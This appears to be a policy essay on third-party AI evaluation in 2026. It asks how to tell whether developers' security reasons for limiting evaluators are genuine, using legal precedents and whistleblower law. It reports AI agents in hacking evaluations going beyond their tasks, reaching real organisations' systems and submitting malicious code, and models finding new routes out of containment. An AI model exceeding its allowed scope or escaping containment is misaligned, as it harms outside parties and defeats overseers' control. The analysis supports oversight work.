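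The dismissals could reduce METR's access to staff without any change to a contract. An engineer who saw METR's main contact leave with a guard may answer METR's next question more cautiously or pass it to a lawyer. The three said in their letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They had already left the company, so they must have learned this from people still inside. METR could check for this effect on access by comparing how quickly and fully OpenAI's staff answered its questions before and after October. A decline would show the effect, but not that OpenAI's leaders wanted it.

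### What whistleblower laws let employees say

Signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, fills part of that gap. Since January 2026, it has protected employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report violations of the Act, and they can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer may not forbid these reports by contract or punish the people who make them.

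The protection depends on who receives the report. SB 53 lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists or private evaluators, and it doesn't cover social media posts. This law could therefore have protected Korbak for telling his manager about a catastrophic danger, but not for giving METR the same information.

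Most limits on outside testing would not qualify either. An employee who thinks METR should have had another week with a model is describing a poor test, which is rarely a catastrophic danger in itself. But large developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, and the Act prohibits materially misleading statements about such risks. An employee who knew that her company had exaggerated an evaluator's role could probably report it. She would have a weaker case if the company had described a short test accurately but not said why it was short.

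In court, SB 53 applies something close to a test for the main motive. The employee first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. When the employee did commit a breach but the company also wanted to retaliate, this rule puts most of the burden on the company, which holds the records. The three researchers would first have to show that they had made a protected report, and being dismissed for messages to METR might not be enough.

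The law does much more to get information to officials than to the public. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law, and the attorney general's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will give only anonymous, combined information. The public may never hear from an employee who follows the protected route. Public letters therefore come disproportionately from people who have already lost their jobs or have decided to accept the risk.

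Some information becomes public when the state sues. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but even officials with subpoena power evidently struggled to get documents.

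Employees can also sue on their own behalf. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a California state court case in which a former engineer says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok. If Korbak, Wang or Balesni sued OpenAI, their lawyers could ask for the investigators' report, the email logs and the messages to METR, and a judge could order OpenAI to hand them over. A private settlement would probably keep those documents out of public view.

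## Checking whether outside testing poses a real security risk

Insiders and journalists can seldom show whether a developer's security concern is well founded. Since the summer of 2026, readers have been able to check many such concerns against incident reports published by evaluators and developers. They first need to identify the specific danger, because "security" can refer to several, and each comes mainly from a different kind of access.

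### Which access raises which risk

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take. An evaluator who sends prompts through an interface never holds the weights, so fear of losing them is a weak reason to limit that kind of access. It is a much better reason to refuse to put a copy of the model on the evaluator's own machines.

Trade secrets can leak through narrower access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They also warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

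The danger of misuse is greatest with a helpful-only model or an ordinary model with its filters off. The harm a stolen password can do therefore depends on which models it gives access to.

A test can also hurt people who aren't involved in it. This usually requires an agent that can use tools by itself and a route from the test environment to the internet. A model that only answers biology questions can't break into anyone's server, even if its answers are dangerous.

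| Danger | Access that raises it most | Access that hardly raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A copy on the evaluator's machines | Prompts sent through an interface |
| Leaked secrets | Next-word probabilities, training details, internal documents | Answers from a model already on sale |
| Misuse of a model | Helpful-only versions, filters switched off, further training | The public version with its usual filters |
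| Stolen credentials | Remote logins to unreleased or unfiltered models | Supervised work on the developer's machines |
| Harm to outside systems | Agents with tools and a route to the internet | Text-only tests, reading documents |

Time limits are a poor response to these dangers. A four-week login gives a thief more chances than a one-week login, but the developer can reduce that risk by monitoring its use. Publication limits can prevent leaks, but they don't stop a thief or contain an agent.

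### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on two simulated networks for hacking practice. It gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

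The 19 actions make the problem look more widespread than it was, because most were part of one sustained effort by one agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions both came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs with such actions were among Mythos 5's 43.

None of the agents broke out of AISI's test environment. AISI had opened the route to the internet on purpose, and it acknowledges that it didn't reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour.

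Irregular ran hacking exercises in which models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. The company had also made up a company name for the exercises that happened to match a real website, and some models attacked the site as if it were part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found them by searching 141,006 of its past test runs. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In the worst incident, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company had noticed the misconfiguration before Anthropic's search in July.

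The companies count these events differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three scenarios. Someone who added up the disclosures could count the same fault several times.

Anthropic was partly at fault too, because its prompt wrongly ruled out internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The runs were part of Anthropic's evaluation programme and used an environment that Irregular supplied, so keeping outside staff away from the model might not have prevented anything.

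Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration had given Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered that company's internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Irregular as the evaluator.

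METR (2026) reports that in March a human attacker found one of its access keys on a researcher's personal server and used it for three weeks. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its normal work already uses so many credits.

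A second incident, in May, did less damage but is better evidence for developers' fears. Attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website exposed a database of unpublished results that mistakenly included some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

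A developer who worries about evaluators' passwords or badly sealed test environments can therefore point to real cases. None of these reports describes stolen weights, a leaked trade secret or an evaluator who deliberately misused a model. Such incidents might go undisclosed, but the 2026 record gives much more reason to fear careless evaluators than dishonest ones. Developers can be careless too, since the models in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI.

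Experts disagreed about how hard the problem is to fix. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping tested models offline was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, thought the field probably needed new best practices. The difficulty affects how long a developer can reasonably restrict outside testing, since an evaluator can repair a basic fault in days.

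Irregular's account supports both views. It says better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. But it also says nobody saw them sooner because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of intended attacks.

### OpenAI's review of outside testing

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed how its models had been involved in incidents at AISI and Irregular, and announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The incidents justify some parts of that review more than others.

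| Subject of the review | What happened | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on scope | AISI didn't tell agents how they could use the internet; Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to search | Strong |
| Isolation | Irregular's offline exercises were online | Strong |
| Requests for internet access | AISI had enabled it on purpose; at Irregular it was an accident | Strong for AISI, weak for Irregular |
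| Requests for lowered safeguards | Both evaluators tested models without the usual filters | Mixed |
| Handling credentials | METR lost a key; an agent at AISI reused a credential that another had left in public | Moderate |
| Monitoring and stopping tests | Problems went unnoticed for days at AISI, weeks at METR and months at Irregular | Strong |
| Reporting incidents | AISI found the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August | Moderate |

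The support for restricting access to models with lowered safeguards is mixed. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did, but evaluators have to switch such safeguards off to measure what a model can do. Anthropic concludes that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This supports sealing the test environment first, so a developer needs a further reason to refuse these models to an evaluator that has a well-sealed environment.

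Internet access involves a similar trade-off. Irregular argues that some tests need it because real attackers use the internet, and a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. AISI intends to keep some access but control it closely and justify it each time. According to one unnamed person quoted by Semafor, Irregular has cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process for containing models. If so, the fact that a late-2026 test ran offline doesn't by itself show that the developer insisted on it.

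The incidents don't support several other common restrictions, such as hiding a model's reasoning or its training details. Anthropic used its models' written reasoning to work out when the models realised their targets were real, which is a reason to show evaluators more of it. The incidents don't justify shorter tests either. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and somebody has to check the network connections and invented company names before each run. Irregular doesn't blame its deadlines, but a longer schedule would probably have made the mistakes easier to catch.

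OpenAI took several relevant steps in the following months, though it is unclear which of them resulted from the review. A few days after announcing the review, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news article on the congressman's website, reports that OpenAI halted some internal work on Astra and introduced isolated test environments and more monitoring.

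In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors and said it would let them in earlier in a model's development. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to test its safeguards with grey-box access and to examine how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes (sealed test environments). Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

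OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes stronger containment for the company's own training and evaluation, including offline environments. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences, the models found new paths to the internet. This suggests that an evaluator could not make its environment perfectly safe by copying a developer's. The work also suggests that OpenAI took containment seriously even where no outsider was involved, which makes its concern about evaluators' environments more believable.

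### Limits that governments imposed

The US government prompted some restrictions in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the policy, describes both cases in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

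Sam Altman called the limited release of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. This is unusually direct evidence of a main motive, because Altman described what the company would have done without the government's request. The think tank argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. On either account, OpenAI limited the release because the government asked it to. The government may have been motivated by security, but that doesn't mean OpenAI was.

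Both measures concerned release to customers, and it is less clear whether they affected outside testers. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Taken literally, that would have covered AISI and perhaps foreign staff at American evaluators, but it is unclear whether any of them lost access. The models were available again on 1 July, and AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any interruption to AISI's access had ended by then.

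The limited release of GPT-5.6 doesn't appear to have excluded METR, which published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June after receiving deep access. By late July, AISI was testing the model too. The White House's September request to withhold new models from AISI is a much clearer case of a government limiting an outside tester.

The US administration hasn't published its framework for testing frontier models, so outsiders don't know whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A developer could therefore cite the framework to AISI as a reason not to share a model, truthfully or not, and outsiders would have no text to check. They could still ask the developer which agency gave the instruction and when, which should be less sensitive than the framework itself.

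### Safer access and what it costs

An outside evaluator can reduce the security risk with its own confidentiality rules. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about the model, and they use an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Nobody else at METR can generate or read its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips.

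Restricting sensitive access to a few people limited the damage in March, because the thief took the key of a researcher who couldn't open any unreleased models. The May bug shows how such restrictions can fail, since they may not cover a set of results put in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems.

These rules also make developers' restrictions harder to see. METR's staff may comment on a developer using only public information. METR's list of easy mistakes includes confirming that it lacks access to something, because that reveals information by exclusion. So a METR employee asked whether a developer withheld a model may have to avoid the question, even if the developer never requested secrecy.

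When evaluators work at the developer's offices, a thief can steal less from them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that such arrangements can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include a secure on-site environment.

The main drawback of on-site evaluation is the staff time it requires. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes staff working on site for six weeks. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research commits six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if all are full-time. A small evaluator can't do that for every developer at once. On-site evaluators also depend on their host for equipment and entry, which could make it awkward to publish an unwelcome finding. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions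 and limits of its work, which should help.

Testing at the developer's site does less to protect outside systems. An agent can escape from a developer's network or an evaluator's, so a hacking test needs good containment wherever it runs.

Secure interfaces protect the weights well by keeping them on the developer's servers, but they can still leak details of the architecture if they return next-word probabilities. The developer also has to build the interface and keep it running.

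Privacy-preserving methods could in principle let evaluators check more of a developer's claims with less access to confidential material. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer where a test can run without the evaluator seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show that a statement about its training data is true without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A developer that called these tools unready in early 2026 had a fair point, but it could still have offered evaluators a supervised room to work in.

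### From a real danger to a motive

Suppose in September 2026 a developer refuses to give an evaluator a helpful-only model for a hacking test and cites the incidents at AISI and Irregular. The danger is well documented, so the developer may well be sincere, but a company that mainly feared embarrassing results could cite the same incidents just as accurately.

If developers with a security motive would cite security incidents nine times in ten, and developers with a commercial motive would cite them six times in ten, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A reader who had thought the two motives equally likely should then put the security motive at 60%. These figures are invented, but the ratio can't be large if the incidents are a convenient explanation for developers with either motive. To learn more, the reader has to look at how the developer behaves, including whether it accepts a safer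 arrangement for testing.

The July incidents can't explain why OpenAI gave METR only "a subset" of its internal results on o3 in April 2025, because they happened later. Even if they had come first, they wouldn't explain why OpenAI withheld test results, because test results can't attack a website. OpenAI may already have feared leaks, but evidence of that fear has to come from 2025.

Developers that knew about these dangers also gave some evaluators more access. Within four months of the incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that evaluators would work inside the company. A developer can therefore take the risk seriously and still let evaluators in, so a real risk can't by itself explain why a developer kept them out in another case. However, OpenAI's assessors work in a secure on-site environment, so their access doesn't show that it would be safe to give an outside laboratory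 an unfiltered model.

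## Testing whether a stated security reason is a pretext

Outsiders can't know what executives were thinking when they cited a danger, but they can compare the reason the developer gave with what it did before and afterwards. Courts, a regulator and a trade panel have made similar comparisons in other fields, and their decisions suggest seven tests. The examples in the table are invented.

| Test | A developer would pass if | A developer would fail if |
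|---|---|---|
| Does the authority it cites agree? | The agency confirms that its order covers evaluators | The agency replies that its order allows exceptions |
| Does the restriction reduce the named danger? | It fears theft of the weights, so it offers an interface instead of a copy | It fears theft of the weights, so it bars evaluators from publishing their scores |
| Do others with similar access face the same limit? | Customers and evaluators both lose the unfiltered model | A business partner keeps the unfiltered model on a less secure network |
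| Did it offer a safer alternative? | It invites the evaluator to work in a supervised room | It rejects the evaluator's offer to work there and suggests nothing else |
| Did it give the reason before the dispute? | A policy from January explains a refusal in June | The reason first appears after the evaluator complains in public |
| Is the reason specific? | It names the model, the danger and the missing safeguard | It says only "security" |
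| Does the limit end when the danger does? | It restores access once the evaluator has fixed the fault | It confirms that the evaluator has fixed the fault but keeps the ban |

Applying all seven tests is safer than relying on one, because haste or poor communication can make an honest company fail any of them, and a company with something to hide can pass several by planning ahead.

### Whether the cited authority agrees

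When a company says that a law or an official order required it to act, someone outside the company can confirm or deny the claim. This happened in 2021, when Facebook cut off a group of researchers at New York University. Of the cases discussed here, this is the closest to a limit on AI evaluation, because a private company restricted outsiders who were studying it and said it did so to protect other people.

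The researchers ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which recorded the ads Facebook showed them and how advertisers had targeted those ads. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and their access to its platform. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, said the company did this to stop unauthorised scraping, the automated copying of data from its site, and to protect privacy "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had imposed that order in 2019.

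Facebook seemed to be claiming that the FTC's order had left it no choice. But according to the Lincoln Daily News, a Facebook spokesman then told Wired that the order was not a reason to disable the accounts. He said the order required Facebook to have privacy rules, which the researchers had broken. On 5 August, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". Levine complained that Facebook had not told the agency it would cite the order. He hoped the company wasn't using privacy as a pretext, but said it was not the FTC's role to resolve the dispute.

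Levine's letter shows that the order didn't compel Facebook to act, but not that Facebook's concern about privacy was false. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the FTC, argued that any outside tool could leak data and that the order greatly increased Facebook's legal risk if one did. Tromble (2021) relays this argument in *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* and accepts part of it. She also concedes that the FTC would never have promised in advance not to pursue Facebook if something went wrong.

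The test misleads mainly when an official says that a rule allows exceptions, a company's lawyers say that making one would be risky, and both are telling the truth. Even then, the company's fear of a penalty would be a commercial motive, not a security one.

Tromble thinks Facebook could have asked the FTC beforehand and chose not to because it expected an unwelcome answer. If the agency had ignored the question, she adds, Facebook's decision would have been easier to defend. An AI developer that cites a government instruction can also be judged by whether it asked the agency if the instruction covers evaluators. But Levine answered for the FTC in public, whereas an agency that has given a confidential instruction may refuse to comment. Many developers cite no authority, so this test can't be applied to them.

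### Whether the restriction reduces the named danger

A company that fears a particular harm should choose a measure that makes that harm less likely. The evidence on whether Facebook did so is mixed. Clark wrote that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other data, some of it about people who had never installed it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* says the extension collected ads and information about their targeting, but no personal posts or details about friends. The two may partly disagree about whose data counts, since an ad carries the advertiser's name.

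A letter published by Senator Warner's office (2021) asked Facebook what evidence it had that the research exposed anyone's personal information without consent. It is also unclear whether closing the researchers' own accounts would stop the extension from collecting data, since it ran in volunteers' browsers.

A World Trade Organization panel applied a much weaker form of this test in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). In 2016, Russia required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter through Belarus, and banned some goods from crossing Russia without special permission. Ukraine complained that this broke trade rules. Russia relied on an exception that lets a country protect its essential security interests during a war or other international emergency. Ukraine replied that Russia was retaliating because Ukraine had chosen closer economic ties with the European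 Union.

The panel held that a country must use the exception in good faith and can't relabel trade interests as security interests. But it asked only whether Russia's measures were so remote from the emergency that security was an implausible explanation. Russia met this test because the measures restricted traffic across a border affected by armed conflict. The panel accepted that the 2016 measures were an immediate response to Ukraine's trade agreement with the EU, but considered this only part of the background because the agreement and the conflict were connected.

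*Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the case, found "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and questioned whether Russia had acted in good faith. A test of plausibility alone will let many pretexts through, because a restriction can plausibly protect security and still have a commercial motive. Almost any limit on an AI evaluator would pass. The panel had reason to be lenient because the treaty lets each country judge what its own security requires. No treaty gives a developer that discretion, so readers can reasonably expect a closer fit between its restriction and the danger it names.

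Readers who expect a restriction to match its stated security reason too closely will mistake clumsiness for dishonesty. A security team with an hour to respond to a leak may switch off every outside account because it has no quick way to switch off only the dangerous ones.

### Whether others with similar access face the same limit

Someone who thinks a kind of access is dangerous should worry about everyone who has it, and should not seek more of it elsewhere. A US judge applied similar reasoning to a government's stated security reason in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

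Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in August. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, and wrote that this was not "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage.

In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk. The courts applied different laws, so the rulings don't flatly contradict each other. But they show that judges can examine much the same conduct and disagree about whether the security concern had substance.

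Tromble made a similar objection to Facebook's treatment of the researchers. Businesses and software developers could get approved access to Facebook data that academics could not, and many commercial scrapers were still copying data from the site. She asked why Facebook would not allow a research tool with strong privacy protections. According to Clark's post, Facebook acts against scraping when it finds it. That partly answers her question, since the company may not have found the commercial scrapers yet.

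The test misleads when people only appear to have the same access. An employee who uses a helpful-only model may work on a monitored computer and can be fired for misusing the model. A customer may have the same model as an evaluator, but with the filters on. A fair comparison needs the same version of the model, the same safeguards and similar security around the user. If a developer sends an unfiltered model to a cybersecurity customer but refuses it to an evaluator with an equally secure network, the developer should explain why.

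### Whether the company offered a safer alternative

A company worried only about theft or misuse has reason to welcome an arrangement that prevents them, but one worried about what testers might find will still object. An offer of this kind was a factor in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court case that established how American courts treat military secrets.

In 1948, an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a highly secret mission. It offered instead to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members, who could testify about anything that wasn't classified. The trial judge ordered the government to produce the report so the court could decide whether it contained secrets.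 When the government declined, the judge ruled for the widows.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision, concluding from the circumstances of the flight that there was a "reasonable danger" that releasing the report would expose military secrets. It held that where such a danger exists, a court should not insist on reading the document, even in private. How far a court should probe the claim of secrecy depends on how badly the side seeking the document needs it. The widows had weakened their claim by not questioning the crew, who might have explained the crash without revealing secrets, since nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused it.

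The privilege in *Reynolds* belongs to the government, so a developer can't claim it, and usually doesn't need to, because nobody can order the developer to give an evaluator anything. But the principle that greater need justifies closer scrutiny applies to developers too. If an evaluator could answer its question equally well by testing the model in a supervised room, the developer's refusal to send the model out is less suspicious than it would be if the evaluator had no other way to find out.

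According to Clark, Facebook had also invited the researchers to use its own data set on ads from the 2020 US elections instead, which was more comprehensive than theirs, but they declined. The offer is some evidence that Facebook was sincere about privacy. But Facebook had compiled the data, so the researchers could hardly have used it to check whether Facebook was leaving anything out.

The test is easiest to misread when an alternative protects the company from scrutiny as well as from the danger. Suppose a developer refuses to show an evaluator a model's raw chain of thought and offers summaries written by its own staff. The summaries may be enough for studying how the model plans a task, but they would be a poor substitute for someone checking whether the developer has overlooked signs of deception. It also matters who would have to do the work. If a developer turns down a safe alternative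 that would occupy its engineers for a month, its motive may have more to do with the schedule than with the findings.

### Whether the reason came before the dispute

A reason someone thought of after making a decision can't have caused it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) examined such a case in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, although the stated reason concerned voting rights, not security.

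In March 2018, the US Secretary of Commerce decided to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. Opponents sued, and during the case the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record.

The documents and later testimony didn't match this explanation. The Secretary had begun working to add the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but saw his own job as to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from two offices that had no role in enforcing the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney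 General. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the letter requesting the question, and the Justice Department declined an offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

In the citizenship case, the Court found a "significant mismatch" between the decision and the explanation, and sent the matter back to the department. It did not hold that the citizenship question was unlawful. It also said that courts may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated ones. In this case, however, the only stated reason seemed contrived.

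A reason can be sound without being why an agency acted. Murray (2020), in *Pretext in Administrative Law*, imagines a broadcasting regulator that restricts nudity to please the president by appealing to a bloc of voters. The regulator has also reasonably concluded that nudity harms children, but a challenger could argue that this conclusion was a pretext.

The Court's distinction between an additional reason and a contrived one helps in judging developers because it separates mixed motives from pretext. The Court's method is much harder to apply to them, because a US agency has to disclose the basis for its decisions, whereas a private company generally owes an evaluator no explanation. Without the internal documents, the public would have seen only one department making a routine request to another. Even with those documents, the Court thought no single step was improper and relied on the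 whole sequence. An outsider judging a developer usually has only a few dated statements, contracts and emails.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, thought even the census evidence was too weak to show pretext. He warned that political opponents can easily generate controversy by alleging pretext. AI developers also face determined critics, so the number of people accusing a company of hiding its motives isn't evidence that it is hiding them.

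The timing mostly supports Facebook. Clark says the company told the researchers in summer 2020, before they launched the extension, that it would break Facebook's terms, and sent a formal letter in October. Facebook therefore didn't invent its objection to scraping when it closed their accounts the following August. In Lin's March decision, the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the timing counted against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it offered no evidence that anyone there had thought the company a security risk before their dispute.

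The timing of an explanation can mislead in both directions. A developer may explain itself late because nobody asked earlier, or because the employee who knew the reason had never written it down. An early explanation may be a standard clause that lawyers put in every contract in case the company needs it.

### Whether the reason is specific

A precise reason gives outsiders something to check, and a company risks more by making one up. The WTO panel required Russia to describe its security interests well enough to show that they were real, and said the description must be more specific the further a situation is from armed conflict. Russia had only alluded to the security of its border with Ukraine, but the panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict made what Russia had left unsaid obvious.

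The same sliding scale works for developers. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached outside systems, so a developer that won't let an evaluator run hacking agents on the open internet barely needs to explain why. If it cites security to withhold the number of questions in one of its own safety tests, it needs to explain much more, because the danger isn't apparent.

*Reynolds* also requires the head of the department that controls the material to make the claim formally, after personally considering it. Developers don't have to follow this rule, but an evaluator can ask which executive made the decision and whether that person considered this particular evaluation. If a press officer gives the reason and nobody will say who decided, the stated reason may have little to do with the decision.

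Specific detail can make a weak reason sound stronger than it is, especially when a skilled communications team writes the statement, while a security engineer with a genuine concern may write only one vague line. Readers should therefore give credit for details they can check, such as a date or a known software flaw, and little credit for technical language alone.

### Whether the limit ends when the danger does

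A limit imposed because of a particular danger should end, or at least loosen, once the danger has passed. The White House reportedly withdrew its request to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026. This is what one would expect if the request was a temporary measure to secure American systems first, but diplomatic pressure could also explain the withdrawal.

A pretext is easier to recognise over several rounds of objections. Suppose a developer withholds a model because an evaluator's network isn't sealed. The evaluator seals it, and an outside firm confirms the work. The developer then objects that the evaluator hasn't vetted its staff and, once it has, that its insurance is too low. Each objection might be reasonable, but together they suggest that the network wasn't the deciding reason. The developer would have been more convincing if it had listed all its requirements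 at the start.

When a limit outlasts its original reason, the innocent explanation is usually inertia. The manager who imposed it may have moved to another team, and her successor may not know that the evaluator has fixed the fault that prompted it. The developer may also have a new and genuine reason to keep the limit because its models have become more capable, in which case it should be able to say what changed. In both cases, the evaluator can learn more by asking for a review than by waiting for the limit to lapse.

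### When an unconvincing reason is sincere

Records released after *Reynolds* at first seem to prove that the security claim was a pretext. In 2000, the daughter of one of the observers killed in the crash learned that the government had declassified its records of military aircraft accidents, and she ordered those on the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details and otherwise described the negligence behind the accident. The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had lied about what the report contained and that the widows had therefore settled for too little.

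In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) ruled against the plaintiffs, holding that the Air Force's statement could reasonably be read as truthful. The Secretary of the Air Force had objected to revealing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance", which could cover the workings of the bomber itself. The accident report also named the electronics squadron in charge and said the mission needed a plane that could fly at 20,000 feet or above. Judge Aldisert thought it nearly impossible to know, fifty years later, which small details would have interested a Soviet spy.

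The ruling doesn't prove that the Air Force was sincere. The families had to provide clear and convincing evidence of deliberate fraud, and they could have lost even if the Air Force feared embarrassment as well as spies. FAS's *In the Name of National Security* describes a book by the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, who argues that the Supreme Court could have had the report inspected privately to see whether the secrecy was justified. An inspection in 1953 would at least have let a judge read the report while people still knew which details were sensitive.

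Facebook's statement about the FTC order can also be read as true. The order required a privacy programme, so Facebook could say it had acted "in line with" that programme even though the order didn't require it to close the accounts. The statement implied that the order did require this, which Levine rightly called inaccurate. But a misleading sentence may come from a hurried press team as easily as from a plan to deceive. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* took roughly this view, judging that Facebook was right on the core issue but almost completely wrong in how it acted and explained itself.

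Sometimes a company can't give its reason without causing the harm it fears. Suppose a developer discovers that its latest model can escape from the software used to contain agents, and that several evaluators rely on the same software. The developer suspends their access and says only that it has a security concern. It can't name the flaw until someone has repaired the software, so it has a good reason for failing the test of specificity. That reason no longer justifies its silence if it still won't explain a year after the repair.

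Courts are slow to find pretext partly because the finding has legal consequences. A reader who is only forming an opinion needs less proof, but should still conclude only what the evidence supports. Others can check whether a developer limited evaluators but not customers and has not explained why. Concluding that the developer lied about security requires evidence of what its executives believed, such as internal messages or an admission.

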